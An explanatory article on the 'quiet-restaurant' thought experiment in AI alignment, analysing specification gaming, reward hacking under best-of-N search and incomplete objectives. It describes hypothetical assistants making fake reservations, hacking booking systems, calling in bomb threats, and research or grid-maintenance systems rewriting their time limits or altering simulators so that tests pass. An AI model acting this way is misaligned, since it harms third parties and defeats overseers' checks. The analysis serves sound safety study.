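# When an AI assistant reaches its user's goal by harming other people: the quiet-restaurant example

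## What is the quiet-restaurant example?

The quiet-restaurant example is a thought experiment about AI assistants, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping and booking on a person's behalf. A user asks an assistant to arrange dinner at a quiet restaurant. The assistant books a table, then makes fake reservations for the other tables so that the room stays empty. The user has a quiet dinner, but the restaurant loses most of the evening's business, and the people who wanted those tables eat somewhere else.

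The example belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend and in ways that others can accept. The field's best-known story is the paper-clip maximiser, an imagined superintelligent machine that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and turns the world into them. The restaurant example is much smaller in scale. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) discuss cases of about this size, in which an ordinary assistant satisfies a request in the wrong way. They write that for most of the past decade, a misunderstanding by Siri or Alexa was annoying but not dangerous. They trace the change to the "harness", the ordinary software that lets a language model use a browser, a command line or a payment system, and so make one restaurant reservation or twelve.

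### The request and the plans

Suppose on Monday the user writes, "Book dinner for two on Friday at eight, somewhere quiet." The assistant finds a nearby restaurant with twelve tables and good food, but reviewers complain about the noise on Fridays. All twelve tables are still free. Several plans would give the user a quiet dinner.

| Plan | Why it is quiet | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a quieter restaurant | Fewer guests, or a room that carries less sound | The user, who gives up the better food |
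| Book the same restaurant at half past five | The crowd has not arrived | The user, who eats early |
| Hire the restaurant's private room | A door shuts out the noise | The user, who pays for the room |
| Book one table and fill the rest with fake reservations | Other diners cannot get in | The restaurant and the diners it turns away |

To carry out the last plan, the assistant first reserves a table in the user's name. It then takes the remaining tables for the evening with eleven more reservations, each under a new name and email address. Anyone who checks the booking page after that sees no free tables. The owner, expecting a full house, calls in the usual Friday staff and buys the usual amount of food. At eight on Friday, the user walks into a silent restaurant. By 8:30, the staff have worked out that nobody else is coming, and it is too late to fill most of the tables.

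The user gets a good dinner at the preferred hour for no extra money, and has no reason to suspect anything. The owner loses the takings from eleven tables and still pays for wages and food. The waiters lose their tips. The other diners miss the evening they wanted and never learn why. The company that built the assistant has a satisfied customer, at least until somebody traces the bookings.

### The terms

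*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. The program in the example fits this definition except that it doesn't act in line with the user's expectations. Many writers call the same kind of system an "AI agent", but that term is broader. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini et al., 2025) defines an agent as anything that can perceive its environment and act on it in a goal-directed and autonomous way, which would also cover a robot arm.

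A *criterion* is the feature of the outcome that the user states or the system measures. In this example, the criterion is quiet. A *plan* is a sequence of actions the assistant could take to meet the criterion, and each row of the table above describes one.

The term *third party* comes from law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the American common law of agency, which governs people who act for others. It usually involves an agent, a principal for whom the agent acts, and the third parties with whom the agent deals. The restaurant is a third party in this sense, but the diners are not, because the assistant never deals with them; they only find that the tables are gone. Here, "third party" has a wider meaning and covers anyone the plan affects other than the user and the developer. Gabriel and colleagues treat alignment as a relation between four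 parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes non-users. They write that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal", and one form of misalignment they list is favouring the user disproportionately at society's expense.

*Specification gaming* means satisfying a goal or training signal as literally specified, but in a way its author did not intend. The standard example is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to finish the course, but the score came from hitting targets along the way, and the program scored more by circling through the same few targets and never finishing. In a later case, an AI research assistant working under a time limit tried to rewrite the code that imposed the limit.

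Whether the restaurant example counts as specification gaming depends somewhat on the definition. Gabriel and colleagues describe behaviour that satisfies the literal goal without achieving the intended outcome. That fits the boat, which never finished the race, but the user in the restaurant intended to have a quiet dinner and had one. The fake reservations meet this definition only if the intended outcome includes leaving other people in peace. They easily meet the looser definition from Google DeepMind. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) says specification gaming occurs when an AI system finds a solution that achieves its goals, "but not in the way intended by the human instructing it". Neither definition includes harm to third parties. The boat circled in a simulated harbour and harmed no outsiders, so such harm is a separate feature that needs its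 own terms.

### Harmful means and side effects

A *harmful means* is a step that works because it harms someone. A *side effect* is a harm that accompanies a plan but doesn't help it succeed. The test is whether the plan would still work if the harm were removed and everything else stayed the same.

Suppose the restaurant discovers the false names on Friday afternoon and gives the eleven tables to people on its waiting list. Nobody loses an evening out, and the room is as loud as on any other Friday. The plan fails because keeping those people out was the means of making the room quiet.

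An assistant could instead look for a quiet restaurant by telephoning forty of them at seven in the evening. Waiters would leave customers standing while they answered questions about the noise. That is also a harm, and forty restaurants might be angrier about it than one. But the customers' wait is a side effect, because it doesn't help the assistant find a quiet restaurant. The assistant would learn just as much if every restaurant had a spare person to answer the telephone.

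The same plan can involve harm as a side effect and harm as a means. The owner's lost income is, strictly, a side effect of the fake reservations, because the room would be just as quiet if the user sent a cheque for the whole evening. But the plan only works if the restaurant turns diners away, which requires deceiving the staff, who would release the tables if they knew the truth. The deception also distinguishes the plan from a private hire of the whole restaurant, which turns away the same diners and leaves the same empty room, but with the owner's agreement and at a price the owner has set.

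When harm is a side effect, an assistant can often reduce it without getting a worse result, for example by making its forty calls at three in the afternoon. It can't do this with the fake reservations, because each table it leaves open for a real customer makes the room a little noisier. An assistant that ranks plans by quietness alone will therefore rank the more harmful plan higher.

### Published relatives

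Several writers have described similar cases, most of them involving a place that somebody else already has. The closest in setting comes from Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) imagined asking a model for a reservation at a fully booked restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and replaces an existing guest's name with the user's. The user sees only the new reservation and gives a thumbs up. In April 2025, Dragan and colleagues published a similar example in which an AI system meant to buy cinema tickets might break into the ticketing system to get seats that other people already occupy. In July 2026, Schneier and Raghavan described an assistant that breaks into an airline's database to force a reservation on a sold-out flight.

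*'Agentic' AI is here* (Curley, 2024) describes an example from Gianluca Brero, a researcher at Bryant University, in which a user wants a table at the most fashionable restaurant in town and tells the assistant to do "whatever it takes". Brero asked what would happen if the assistant used a synthetic voice to tell the staff that the reservation was the caller's dying wish. It might also find someone who held a booking and threaten that person into giving it up, a scenario Brero took from the podcast *Hard Fork*.

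In all of these, the user wants something scarce, and a careful person might notice that the request puts the user in competition with whoever holds it. In the quiet-restaurant example, every table is free when the user makes the request, and nothing in the word "quiet" suggests that anyone stands to lose. Other people matter to the plan only because they make noise. The closest parallel on this point is an example by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, from a July 2024 article in *The Atlantic*. As Desai and Riedl recount it, a student asks an AI agent for help coping with a boring class, and the agent calls in a bomb threat. There too, the assistant removes what troubles the user by using an alarm to clear people out of a room.

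Schneier and Raghavan tell a second story in which an assistant invents customers, as it does with the fake reservations. Tickets for a popular concert go on sale through a virtual waiting room that admits buyers a few at a time. An assistant told to buy one ticket rents cloud servers and has them pose as millions of buyers, which improves the user's odds and crowds out everyone else. The assistant in the restaurant story doesn't need to break into anything. It fills in a public booking form, and no single reservation looks wrong. The problem is that it makes so many reservations and nobody intends to keep them. Securing the database would therefore not prevent this plan, although it would stop the film-ticket plan.

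Another related case also involves restaurants and is easy to confuse with this one. Gabriel and colleagues repeat a hypothetical in which a scheduling assistant has correctly learned that its user likes to hold meetings in restaurants. When a pandemic begins, the user no longer wants to, but the assistant keeps arranging these meetings and lies about how well a vaccine works to get the user to attend. That assistant pursues a goal the user has dropped, and the user is the one who falls ill. In the quiet-restaurant example, the user still wants what the assistant is pursuing.

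### What the example is not

The user is not malicious. Dragan and colleagues reserve the word "misuse" for cases in which a human deliberately uses an AI system for harmful purposes, and they treat misalignment, where the system pursues a goal that differs from human intentions, as a separate kind of risk. A user who typed "book out the whole room under false names" would be misusing the assistant, even though the restaurant would receive the same twelve reservations. Brero's user comes closer to misuse than the user who only asks for somewhere quiet, because "whatever it takes" could be read as permission. People understand that phrase to mean "whatever it takes, within reason", and Brero worries that an AI system may not.

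No outsider has taken control of the assistant either. An attacker can plant instructions in the web pages and messages an assistant reads as it works, a technique known as prompt injection. For example, a rival restaurant might hide a line on a review site that tells visiting assistants to block its competitor's tables. The effect on the competitor would be much the same, but somebody would have planned the harm. Schneier and Raghavan exclude prompt injection from the behaviour they want to measure because in their cases nobody is tricking the assistant, and both it and the user are working towards what the user asked for.

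The fake reservations differ from a plain mistake, such as booking Saturday when the user said Friday or returning second-quarter figures when the user asked for the third quarter. An assistant that makes such a mistake fails at the task, while one that makes the fake reservations succeeds. The fake reservations also take some skill, since the assistant has to invent plausible guests and work out which hours to block. Gabriel and colleagues draw a similar line between capability failures, in which a system lacks the skill to do what it was asked, and goal-related failures, in which a highly capable system pursues the wrong goal. Better engineering should make wrong dates rarer, but it won't necessarily make fake reservations rarer, since a less capable assistant could not have made them.

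Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of genie. One misreads a request by taking it literally, as Dionysus did when he gave King Midas the golden touch. An assistant of this kind might send the couple to a restaurant that is closed on Fridays because it would be quiet. The other kind, which they name after the golem of Jewish folklore, does what the user meant but harms whatever is nearby in the process. The fake reservations are mostly a failure of the second kind, though Schneier and Raghavan point out that a single task can go wrong in both ways. People who ask for a quiet restaurant usually want a low murmur from the other tables, and some would not enjoy sitting among eleven empty ones.

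## How does looking for the best plan lead to fake reservations?

An assistant could arrive at the fake reservations without any hostility to the restaurant if the score it uses to compare plans ignores the restaurant's interests. The assistant lists some plans, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes, and carries out the plan with the highest score.

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and colleagues call this "consequentialist reasoning". They think advanced assistants may come to reason this way because looking ahead and comparing options helps with a very wide range of tasks, so training that rewards good performance tends to favour it. They add that a real system may not follow the steps exactly, since it may rely partly on rules and shortcuts, but the steps may still usefully approximate what it does on some tasks.

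Developers usually train a system, freeze its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and then release it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a frozen system isn't explicitly optimising an objective while people use it, although some researchers worry that it may act as if it were. The four steps come closest to literally describing software that generates many candidate answers, scores them all and keeps the best one, a technique known as best-of-N sampling.

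### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A restaurant has twenty tables, and a user has asked for a quiet dinner there. The assistant scores each plan with one formula:

Score = 100 − noise in decibels − 0.1 × pounds the user spends on top of the meal

| Plan | Noise | Extra cost to the user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual table at eight | 70 dB | £0 | 30 |
| Early sitting | 62 dB | £0 | 38 |
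| Private room | 58 dB | £60 | 36 |
| Fake reservations on 12 of the 20 tables | 52 dB | £0 | 48 |

The fake reservations plan scores ten points higher than the next best plan. The assistant's predictions are accurate and its arithmetic is right. But twelve tables that would each have brought in £80 now bring in nothing, and the formula has no term for the restaurant's £960 loss.

Suppose the formula also subtracted *w* points for every pound the restaurant lost. The fake reservations would then score 48 − 960*w*, which is less than the early sitting's 38 if *w* is above about 0.0104. The formula already subtracts 0.1 points for each pound of the user's money, so an assistant that gave the restaurant's money little more than a tenth of that weight would choose the early sitting. If it weighed the two equally, the fake reservations would score −48. The formula's fault is that it leaves out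 the restaurant's loss, since any weight that isn't close to zero would change the choice.

Economists call a harm that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to an AI agent that orders supplies. The order affects a rival's revenue, a manufacturer's cash and perhaps workers' safety, though none of these people took part in the decision to let the agent buy things. The restaurant is in the same position. If the booking site charged a deposit of £10 a table, the twelve fake reservations would cost the user £120. Under the same formula, that plan would lose 12 points and the early sitting would score higher, by 38 to 36.

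The formula also leaves out some of the user's own wishes. It ranks the early sitting above the private room only because it has no term for the inconvenience of eating at half past five. A user who dislikes eating early can at least complain.

Counting the restaurant's loss in a plan's score would not rule out fake reservations. In a noisier restaurant, they might beat the best honest plan by thirty points, and a weight of 0.0104 on the loss would be too small to prevent them. Marklund and colleagues distinguish *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes, from *deontological* ones, which score actions directly. A deontological objective could lower a plan's score for using false names, no matter how quiet the restaurant turned out to be.

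Gabriel and colleagues say that consequentialist reasoning can be dangerous when two conditions hold. The metric must differ a lot from how people would judge the outcome, and it must be possible to score much higher by gaining money, power or other resources. They then expect an assistant to seize resources or resist being switched off. The restaurant formula meets only the first condition. It leaves out the effects on the restaurant, but more power wouldn't make an empty room much quieter. Explaining the fake reservations therefore takes much weaker assumptions than explaining how a machine would take over the world.

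### When a score rewards the harm

A score that ignores a harm doesn't necessarily favour it. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, describe a simulated robot truck that has to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil, which blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The planning program's model includes the oil and its effects, so the program could predict that the animals will be stuck. But its goal is only to get the truck to the factory, and neither cleaning up the oil nor spilling more would help with that.

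The restaurant formula awards points for keeping other diners out, which is worse than giving their interests no weight. It does this even when the rest of the plan is honest. Suppose the assistant finds another restaurant nearby where the noise on Fridays is only 50 decibels. Booking one table there scores 50, which beats the 48 for the fake reservations at the first restaurant. But booking one table there and blocking several others would score more than 50. As long as other diners make some noise and using false names doesn't lower the score, an honest plan will usually have a dishonest version that scores higher.

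### Searching more widely

An assistant can't choose a plan that it never considers. Most people who want a quiet dinner never think of booking the other tables, and an assistant that considers only three or four ordinary ideas may not either. An assistant that considers more plans is more likely to find this one.

Suppose that one plan in every 1,000 is harmful, that every harmful plan outscores every honest one, and that the assistant draws its plans independently at random. If it picks the highest-scoring plan, it will pick a harmful one whenever its list contains one. For a list of *n* plans, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 10 plans, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.9% for 10,000. Only the number of plans changes, so an assistant that behaved well in almost every test with 10 plans could behave badly almost every time with 10,000.

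The calculation assumes that plans are drawn at random, but a language model tends to produce common ideas first. The fake reservations might therefore turn up much later than the calculation suggests, or never. They might also turn up sooner, for example if the model's training had rewarded similar tricks. The calculation shows how a rare possibility can become the usual choice, but not how often this happens.

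John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that the danger comes from the search for plans itself. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised account of a conversation with Wentworth, the two speakers imagine an AI system that only lists plans for a hard task, such as curing cancer, and takes no actions. Wentworth says that most plans that would work involve acquiring resources in ways hostile to human values, because it takes little information to specify an effective plan and a great deal to specify everything people care about. The other speaker suggests that a person could read the plans and reject the bad ones, but adds that the person may not recognise a bad plan and may have to read many of them to reach a good one.

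In the restaurant case, reading the plans would probably work if the assistant described them honestly, because "Reserve twelve tables under false names" is easy to understand and refuse. The second problem would remain, though. On the assumptions above, a list of 10,000 plans would contain about ten harmful ones, all at the top. The user would have to reject about ten plans before reaching an honest one, and the assistant was supposed to save the user this kind of work.

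A commenter on the dialogue objected that the same argument would apply to beating a grandmaster at chess, where it is plainly wrong, since chess programs search through enormous numbers of moves and harm nobody. Another commenter replied that the danger depends on how difficult the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. A chess program can only choose among legal moves. A third commenter imagined a system that could recommend anything that might help the player win. It tells the player to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went, and the grandmaster, realising that the player knows about an affair, tries to lose gracefully.

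Booking dinner is much easier than beating a chess grandmaster, but it can affect other people. The assistant can enter any name into a reservation form, any number of times, so the range of available actions matters at least as much as the difficulty of the task.

### Evidence from best-of-N sampling

When software picks the highest-scoring answer from many candidates, it often picks one that the scoring program has overrated. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest of many bidders on an object of uncertain value has usually overestimated it. As the number of candidates grows, the score of the chosen answer keeps rising, but its true quality may rise at first and then fall.

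Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-N sampling and a family of similar methods, true quality can change direction at most once as the search widens. It may improve throughout, decline throughout, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve, so a wider search is not always harmful. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) relates the result to the extremes of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers. For the restaurant, the equivalent question is whether honest or harmful plans get the highest scores. The calculation with 10,000 plans assumes that harmful ones do.

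An experiment with a simulated robot arm suggests how large this effect can be. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a control program propose up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A second program, the verifier, predicted the result of each sequence and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The tasks included moving objects without touching obstacles or simulated human hands. The researchers ran 60 cases ten times each, first with an accurate verifier and then with verifiers that contained deliberate errors.

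| | Safe completion | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, accurate verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| 75 candidates, flawed verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, a wider search helped even when the verifier was flawed, although it helped less. In some tasks, however, it did harm. When the robot had to put down a banana and one of the flawed verifiers scored the candidates, violations rose from 40% of runs with five candidates to 80% with fifty, and the robot completed the task every time. The comparison used ten runs at each setting, and Khattar and colleagues picked the task because it showed the effect strongly, so it shows that a wider search can make safety worse but not that this is typical.

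The researchers also distinguished two kinds of unsafe choice. In a *missed* unsafe choice, the verifier wrongly predicts that the action is safe. In an *accepted* one, the verifier predicts the violation, but the software selects the action anyway because the progress outweighs the penalty. Missed choices became more common as the search widened. In one test, the software could select only actions that the verifier predicted to be safe, yet the number of unsafe decisions still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75.

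The fake reservations resemble an accepted unsafe choice with no penalty for harming others. The assistant may correctly predict that the restaurant will turn people away. Better predictions won't help, because they only make it more certain that the room will be quiet. The accurate verifier improved safety in the robot experiment because safety made up half of the score, whereas the restaurant formula gives safety no weight.

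### Adding the missing terms

If the designer adds the restaurant's loss to the formula, the assistant could look for a plan that harms someone else. It might send a noisy party at the next table a false message about an emergency at home to get them to leave. The restaurant might lose very little if the party had already paid. If the designer then added a term for frightened customers, the assistant could move on to another plan.

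*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem mathematically. In the model, a person cares about several features of the world, such as quiet, money and good evenings for other people, and always prefers more of each. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of these features. Resources are limited, so once the robot is using them all efficiently, it can increase one feature only by reducing another.

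Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every feature missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible value. To prove this, suppose an unmentioned feature were still above its minimum. The robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in the objective. That would improve its score, so the state could not have been final.

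Their second theorem gives two main conditions under which this leaves the person worse off, with no limit on how much worse. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad for the person, so that no feature can keep rising forever and make up for the loss of the others. Second, at least one unmentioned feature must be able to fall low enough. The robot must also pursue the same objective indefinitely. The result then holds whichever features the designer left out and however the robot searches.

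Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best result is 5 for each feature, a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no feature can fall below zero, the system will raise those two to about 7.1 each and let the other two fall to zero. Revenue and engagement are then both higher than in the best result, but the total is only about 14.1.

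The first theorem describes the restaurant fairly well. The limited resource is the tables, since a table kept empty for quiet can't seat paying customers. The formula includes quiet and the user's money, so a thorough search should lead the assistant to block every table except the user's. The second theorem fits less well because the harm, though real, is limited. A restaurant's takings for one Friday can't fall below zero, and the assistant's task ends when the user goes home.

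The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020), which summarises the referees' opinions for the conference that published it, was favourable overall but raised a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. The restaurant example suggests one reason for that concern, since most everyday tasks end before the damage can grow without limit. Harm is also no longer guaranteed if the robot leaves features the objective doesn't mention as it found them, or if the person can revise the objective along the way.

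Marklund and colleagues ask a related question: how much would a designer have to tell an AI system to make its objective safe? They put a minimum on the amount of information, which has roughly this form:

Information needed ≥ (1 ÷ *p*) × *D*

*D* is larger when safe outcomes are harder to pick out from the rest. *p* is the highest average chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. When *p* is small, the designer needs to describe a long list of safe outcomes, because any single one will probably turn out to be impossible. For a program that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

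Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI system that looks after the software for an electricity grid. Its objective counts power cuts and checks whether the software passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because safety equipment shuts part of the grid down when a sensor reading gets too high. The system therefore loosens the safety limits to reduce the number of power cuts, which makes a serious blackout more likely, and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Designers can usually change the objective to prevent a failure like this once they have identified it, but Marklund and colleagues write that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

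This result depends on a strong assumption. In the basic version, a system that learns how good one outcome is learns nothing about any other. In an extended version, the system can generalise perfectly within a group of similar outcomes, but not between groups. People generalise much more freely. Someone who understands why it is wrong to block tables with false names doesn't need separate instructions about cinema seats or dentists' appointments. If an assistant can do the same, its designer needs to specify much less than the theorem suggests. The theorem also concerns catastrophes, while the restaurant example involves the same mechanism on a much smaller scale.

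### Harmless steps and a harmful plan

So far, the trouble has come from how a complete plan is scored, but a harmful plan can also come from combining harmless steps badly. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) gives another example about booking dinner. An assistant has to find a restaurant that suits everyone in a group, using three small programs. One asks a person which restaurants they like, another finds a restaurant on everyone's list, and the third books a table.

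In the sensible arrangement, the assistant asks everyone which restaurants they like, finds one that suits them all and books it. In the bad arrangement, it asks each person in turn, immediately books a table at every restaurant that person names, and only afterwards looks for one that suits the whole group. If six people name four restaurants each, the assistant makes 24 reservations for one dinner, and the arrangement includes no step for cancelling the other 23.

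Each small program does what it should, and a person who checked them separately would find nothing wrong. Mai and colleagues use the example to explain a weakness in their own proposal for supervising very capable AI systems, in which a system divides a hard task into parts simple enough for a human-level AI to judge. The proposal only works if good parts make a good whole, which they call the "part-to-complete generalization" hypothesis. They expect it to hold to some extent but say researchers still need to test it.

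The extra reservations here are a side effect, since the group would still get its dinner if the other restaurants filled their tables anyway. Nobody has used a false name. But the example shows how the fake reservations could pass a check that looks at one action at a time. Booking a table for four at eight is ordinary for an assistant, and the twelfth booking looks as ordinary as the first. A check for false names would catch the fake reservations but miss the 23 spare ones. To notice those, somebody has to count the reservations and compare the total with the number of dinners the group wants.

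### Would a goal adopted as a means hold the assistant back?

The worked example is arguably too pessimistic because it treats quiet as the assistant's final aim. The user wants quiet only as a means to a pleasant evening. In *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a goal adopted as a means comes with some restraint.

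Their example is a cook whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. The cook doesn't care if the oven melts once the cake is done. But the cook has no cocoa powder, and while getting some, the cook does care about the oven, the eggs and the milk, because the cake still needs them. Getting the cocoa therefore comes with the unstated limit that the cook must not spoil anything else the cake depends on.

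This restraint would improve an assistant's behaviour. An assistant that understood quiet as part of a pleasant evening wouldn't spend the user's whole budget on a private room and leave nothing for food. It would avoid an empty dining room if the user might find one depressing. It would also have some reason to protect the restaurant, because the user's dinner would suffer if the manager saw twelve empty tables at a quarter past eight and sent the chef home, or if the staff traced the reservations and asked the user to leave.

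But these are all reasons to protect things that the user's evening depends on. Once the user has paid the bill, the goal of a good evening gives no more reason to protect the restaurant than the goal of baking a cake gives to protect the oven after the cake is done. The diners who couldn't get a table have even less protection, since the evening goes better without them. Similarly, if the cook buys the last packet of cocoa in the shop, another customer goes without, and the goal of baking a cake gives the cook no reason to mind.

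The restraint could cover more cases if the larger goal were broader or less certain. A user who eats at the restaurant every Friday needs it to stay in business. An assistant that doesn't know what its user will want next month has a reason to keep the restaurant's goodwill. If a company's assistant serves millions of people, some of the diners turned away by the fake reservations might also be the company's customers. Any of these considerations could change the choice in the worked example, where the fake reservations lead by only ten points.

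In each case, however, the protection depends on the stranger being useful to someone the assistant serves. A regular customer's assistant might spare the restaurant because the customer will want to eat there again. A visitor in town for one night will never need the restaurant again, or the people who had hoped to eat there, so the visitor's assistant doesn't have this reason to spare them.

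## Why do users and designers not see it coming?

Most people would reject the plan to make fake reservations if they read it in advance. But someone must first think of the plan or find it, and neither the user nor the designer is well placed to do so. The user, who knows the restaurant and the occasion, doesn't know what the assistant can do. The designer has a fair idea of that but has never heard of this restaurant and will never read most users' requests.

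Even experts can be surprised by the steps an assistant takes. Schneier and Raghavan describe how the AI researcher Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to find the cause of a stray scroll bar in a web app. The model opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the fault and started a local web server to collect measurements. It found the cause, but Willison hadn't asked for any of these steps. Someone who only wants dinner is even less likely to guess how an assistant will arrange it.

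Designers can miss the problem partly because they test far fewer requests than the released assistant will handle. Suppose an assistant would make fake reservations in response to one request in every 10,000. A designer who tries 1,000 typical requests before release has about a 10% chance of seeing this at least once, and would need to try about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If the released assistant then handles a million requests a day, it will make fake reservations in response to about 100 of them.

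### What a request leaves out

People leave most of what they want unsaid. Schneier and Raghavan point out that when you ask a friend for coffee, you don't have to add that you want it brewed and not stolen from somebody else. They also quote an exchange from a 1980s book by the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is. The answer is true but useless to someone who wants a drink, because the water is in the cells of an eggplant.

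A more careful question covers only the circumstances the speaker has thought of, and nobody could list all those that would change the right answer. The website Meaningness describes situations in which the eggplant answer would be sensible. The person asking might want to store something that has to stay dry, or two people lost in the desert might find an eggplant bush growing in a broken refrigerator and squeeze the fruit for water.

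The philosopher Paul Grice explained that people usually understand each other anyway because listeners assume that a speaker is trying to contribute to the purpose of the conversation. In one of his examples, a driver says that the car has run out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver can infer that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell, because otherwise the passer-by would have no reason to mention it.

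Grice also thought that speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, but no more. This explains why a user who asks for "somewhere quiet" doesn't also forbid fake reservations. Telling a human secretary, "Book somewhere quiet, and don't pretend to be eleven other people," would sound very odd, and the secretary might think someone had done that before.

An assistant could ask about whatever the request leaves open. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* gives the example of a lawyer who asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, meaning only among the in-house team. The assistant sends it more widely and breaches confidentiality. One question would have prevented this, but Gabriel and colleagues note that an assistant that asks too many questions is no longer convenient. In the restaurant case, the assistant would naturally ask about the user's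 budget or preferred time. Neither question would reveal the fake reservations, and the assistant would ask about inventing guests only if it had already recognised that the user might object.

### Why a designer can't list every condition

A designer could try to write the missing conditions into the assistant's objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this to drafting a contract. A *complete contingent contract* specifies an agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. It would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the aims of whoever hired the agent, but it is usually impossible to write. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

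Contracts have gaps for several reasons, and most of these also apply to AI systems. The people drafting a contract may fail to think of a circumstance, or may decide that working out how to handle it would take too much work. They may leave out a condition because no court could check it, just as a designer may want an assistant to respect a restaurant's interests but have no good way to measure them. They may also leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate later, as a company might release an assistant and plan to correct it as complaints come in. Only the first of these is a failure of foresight, and in the other cases the designer may know that the gap is there.

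*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. A complete contract would have to define the right behaviour for every input-output pair, and there are far too many possible outputs to go through.

People often work under incomplete contracts, usually without disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room and then finds a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on the boxes, it will ignore the vase. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it, because law and custom supply terms that the contract leaves out. A worker who broke the vase might feel ashamed, lose the job or have to pay for it. A designer used to instructing people may not notice how much those instructions usually depend on implied terms.

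The implied terms are also hard to write down because they depend on the situation. It might be right to knock the vase over if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need. An assistant should reserve every table if the user is holding a wedding party at the restaurant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". A designer can therefore be confident that an objective has gaps without knowing where they are.

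### Plans that people don't consider

People also tend not to look for plans of this kind. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) studied how people judge what someone could do about a problem, such as a car breaking down on the way to the airport. Participants judged 144 actions, which were ordinary (taking a taxi), physically impossible (levitating), immoral (hijacking a car) or irrational (selling the car in exchange for a ride). Half of the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, while the others had time to reflect.

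The time limit made no real difference to judgements about ordinary actions, but people called immoral actions impossible more often when they had to answer quickly. According to Phillips's summary, *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, people in a hurry called the immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40% of the time, while people with time to reflect rarely did. A university news report, the Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017), gives different figures for the immoral actions: as many as half under time pressure and a quarter after reflection.

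The participants were at least shown the immoral action, whereas a user who wants a quiet dinner would have to think of the fake reservations unprompted. In their review, *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) found that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. A preprint by Morris and colleagues describes a two-stage process in which people draw up a short list of actions that have had good results before, then choose among them. This saves a lot of effort but can miss the best choice in an unusual situation. It can also mislead someone trying to predict what an assistant will do, because the assistant may start from a different list.

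*Missing the weird alternative*, an essay on why people overlook such plans, gives the example of someone trying to open a jar with a stuck lid, who doesn't think of using dynamite because the mind searches for plans that the person would want to carry out. The essay then raises the objection that if people could only think of plans they liked, chess players couldn't look for their opponents' best moves. A possible answer is that people can find such moves, but only by deliberately taking the other side's point of view, which they may forget to do with an AI system they feel warmly about. A chess player knows that the opponent wants to win, but the user thinks of the assistant as a helper and imagines what a helper would do.

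This evidence is a better excuse for the user than for the designer. Phillips and Cushman's participants mostly recognised immoral actions as possible once they had time to think. Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger also argue, in *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, that people can adjust what they think about to suit the situation. Somebody whose job was to find the worst ways of making a restaurant quiet would probably think of fake reservations within an afternoon. The company that sells the assistant has a reason to spend an afternoon on this, unlike the user.

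### The unforeseen maximum

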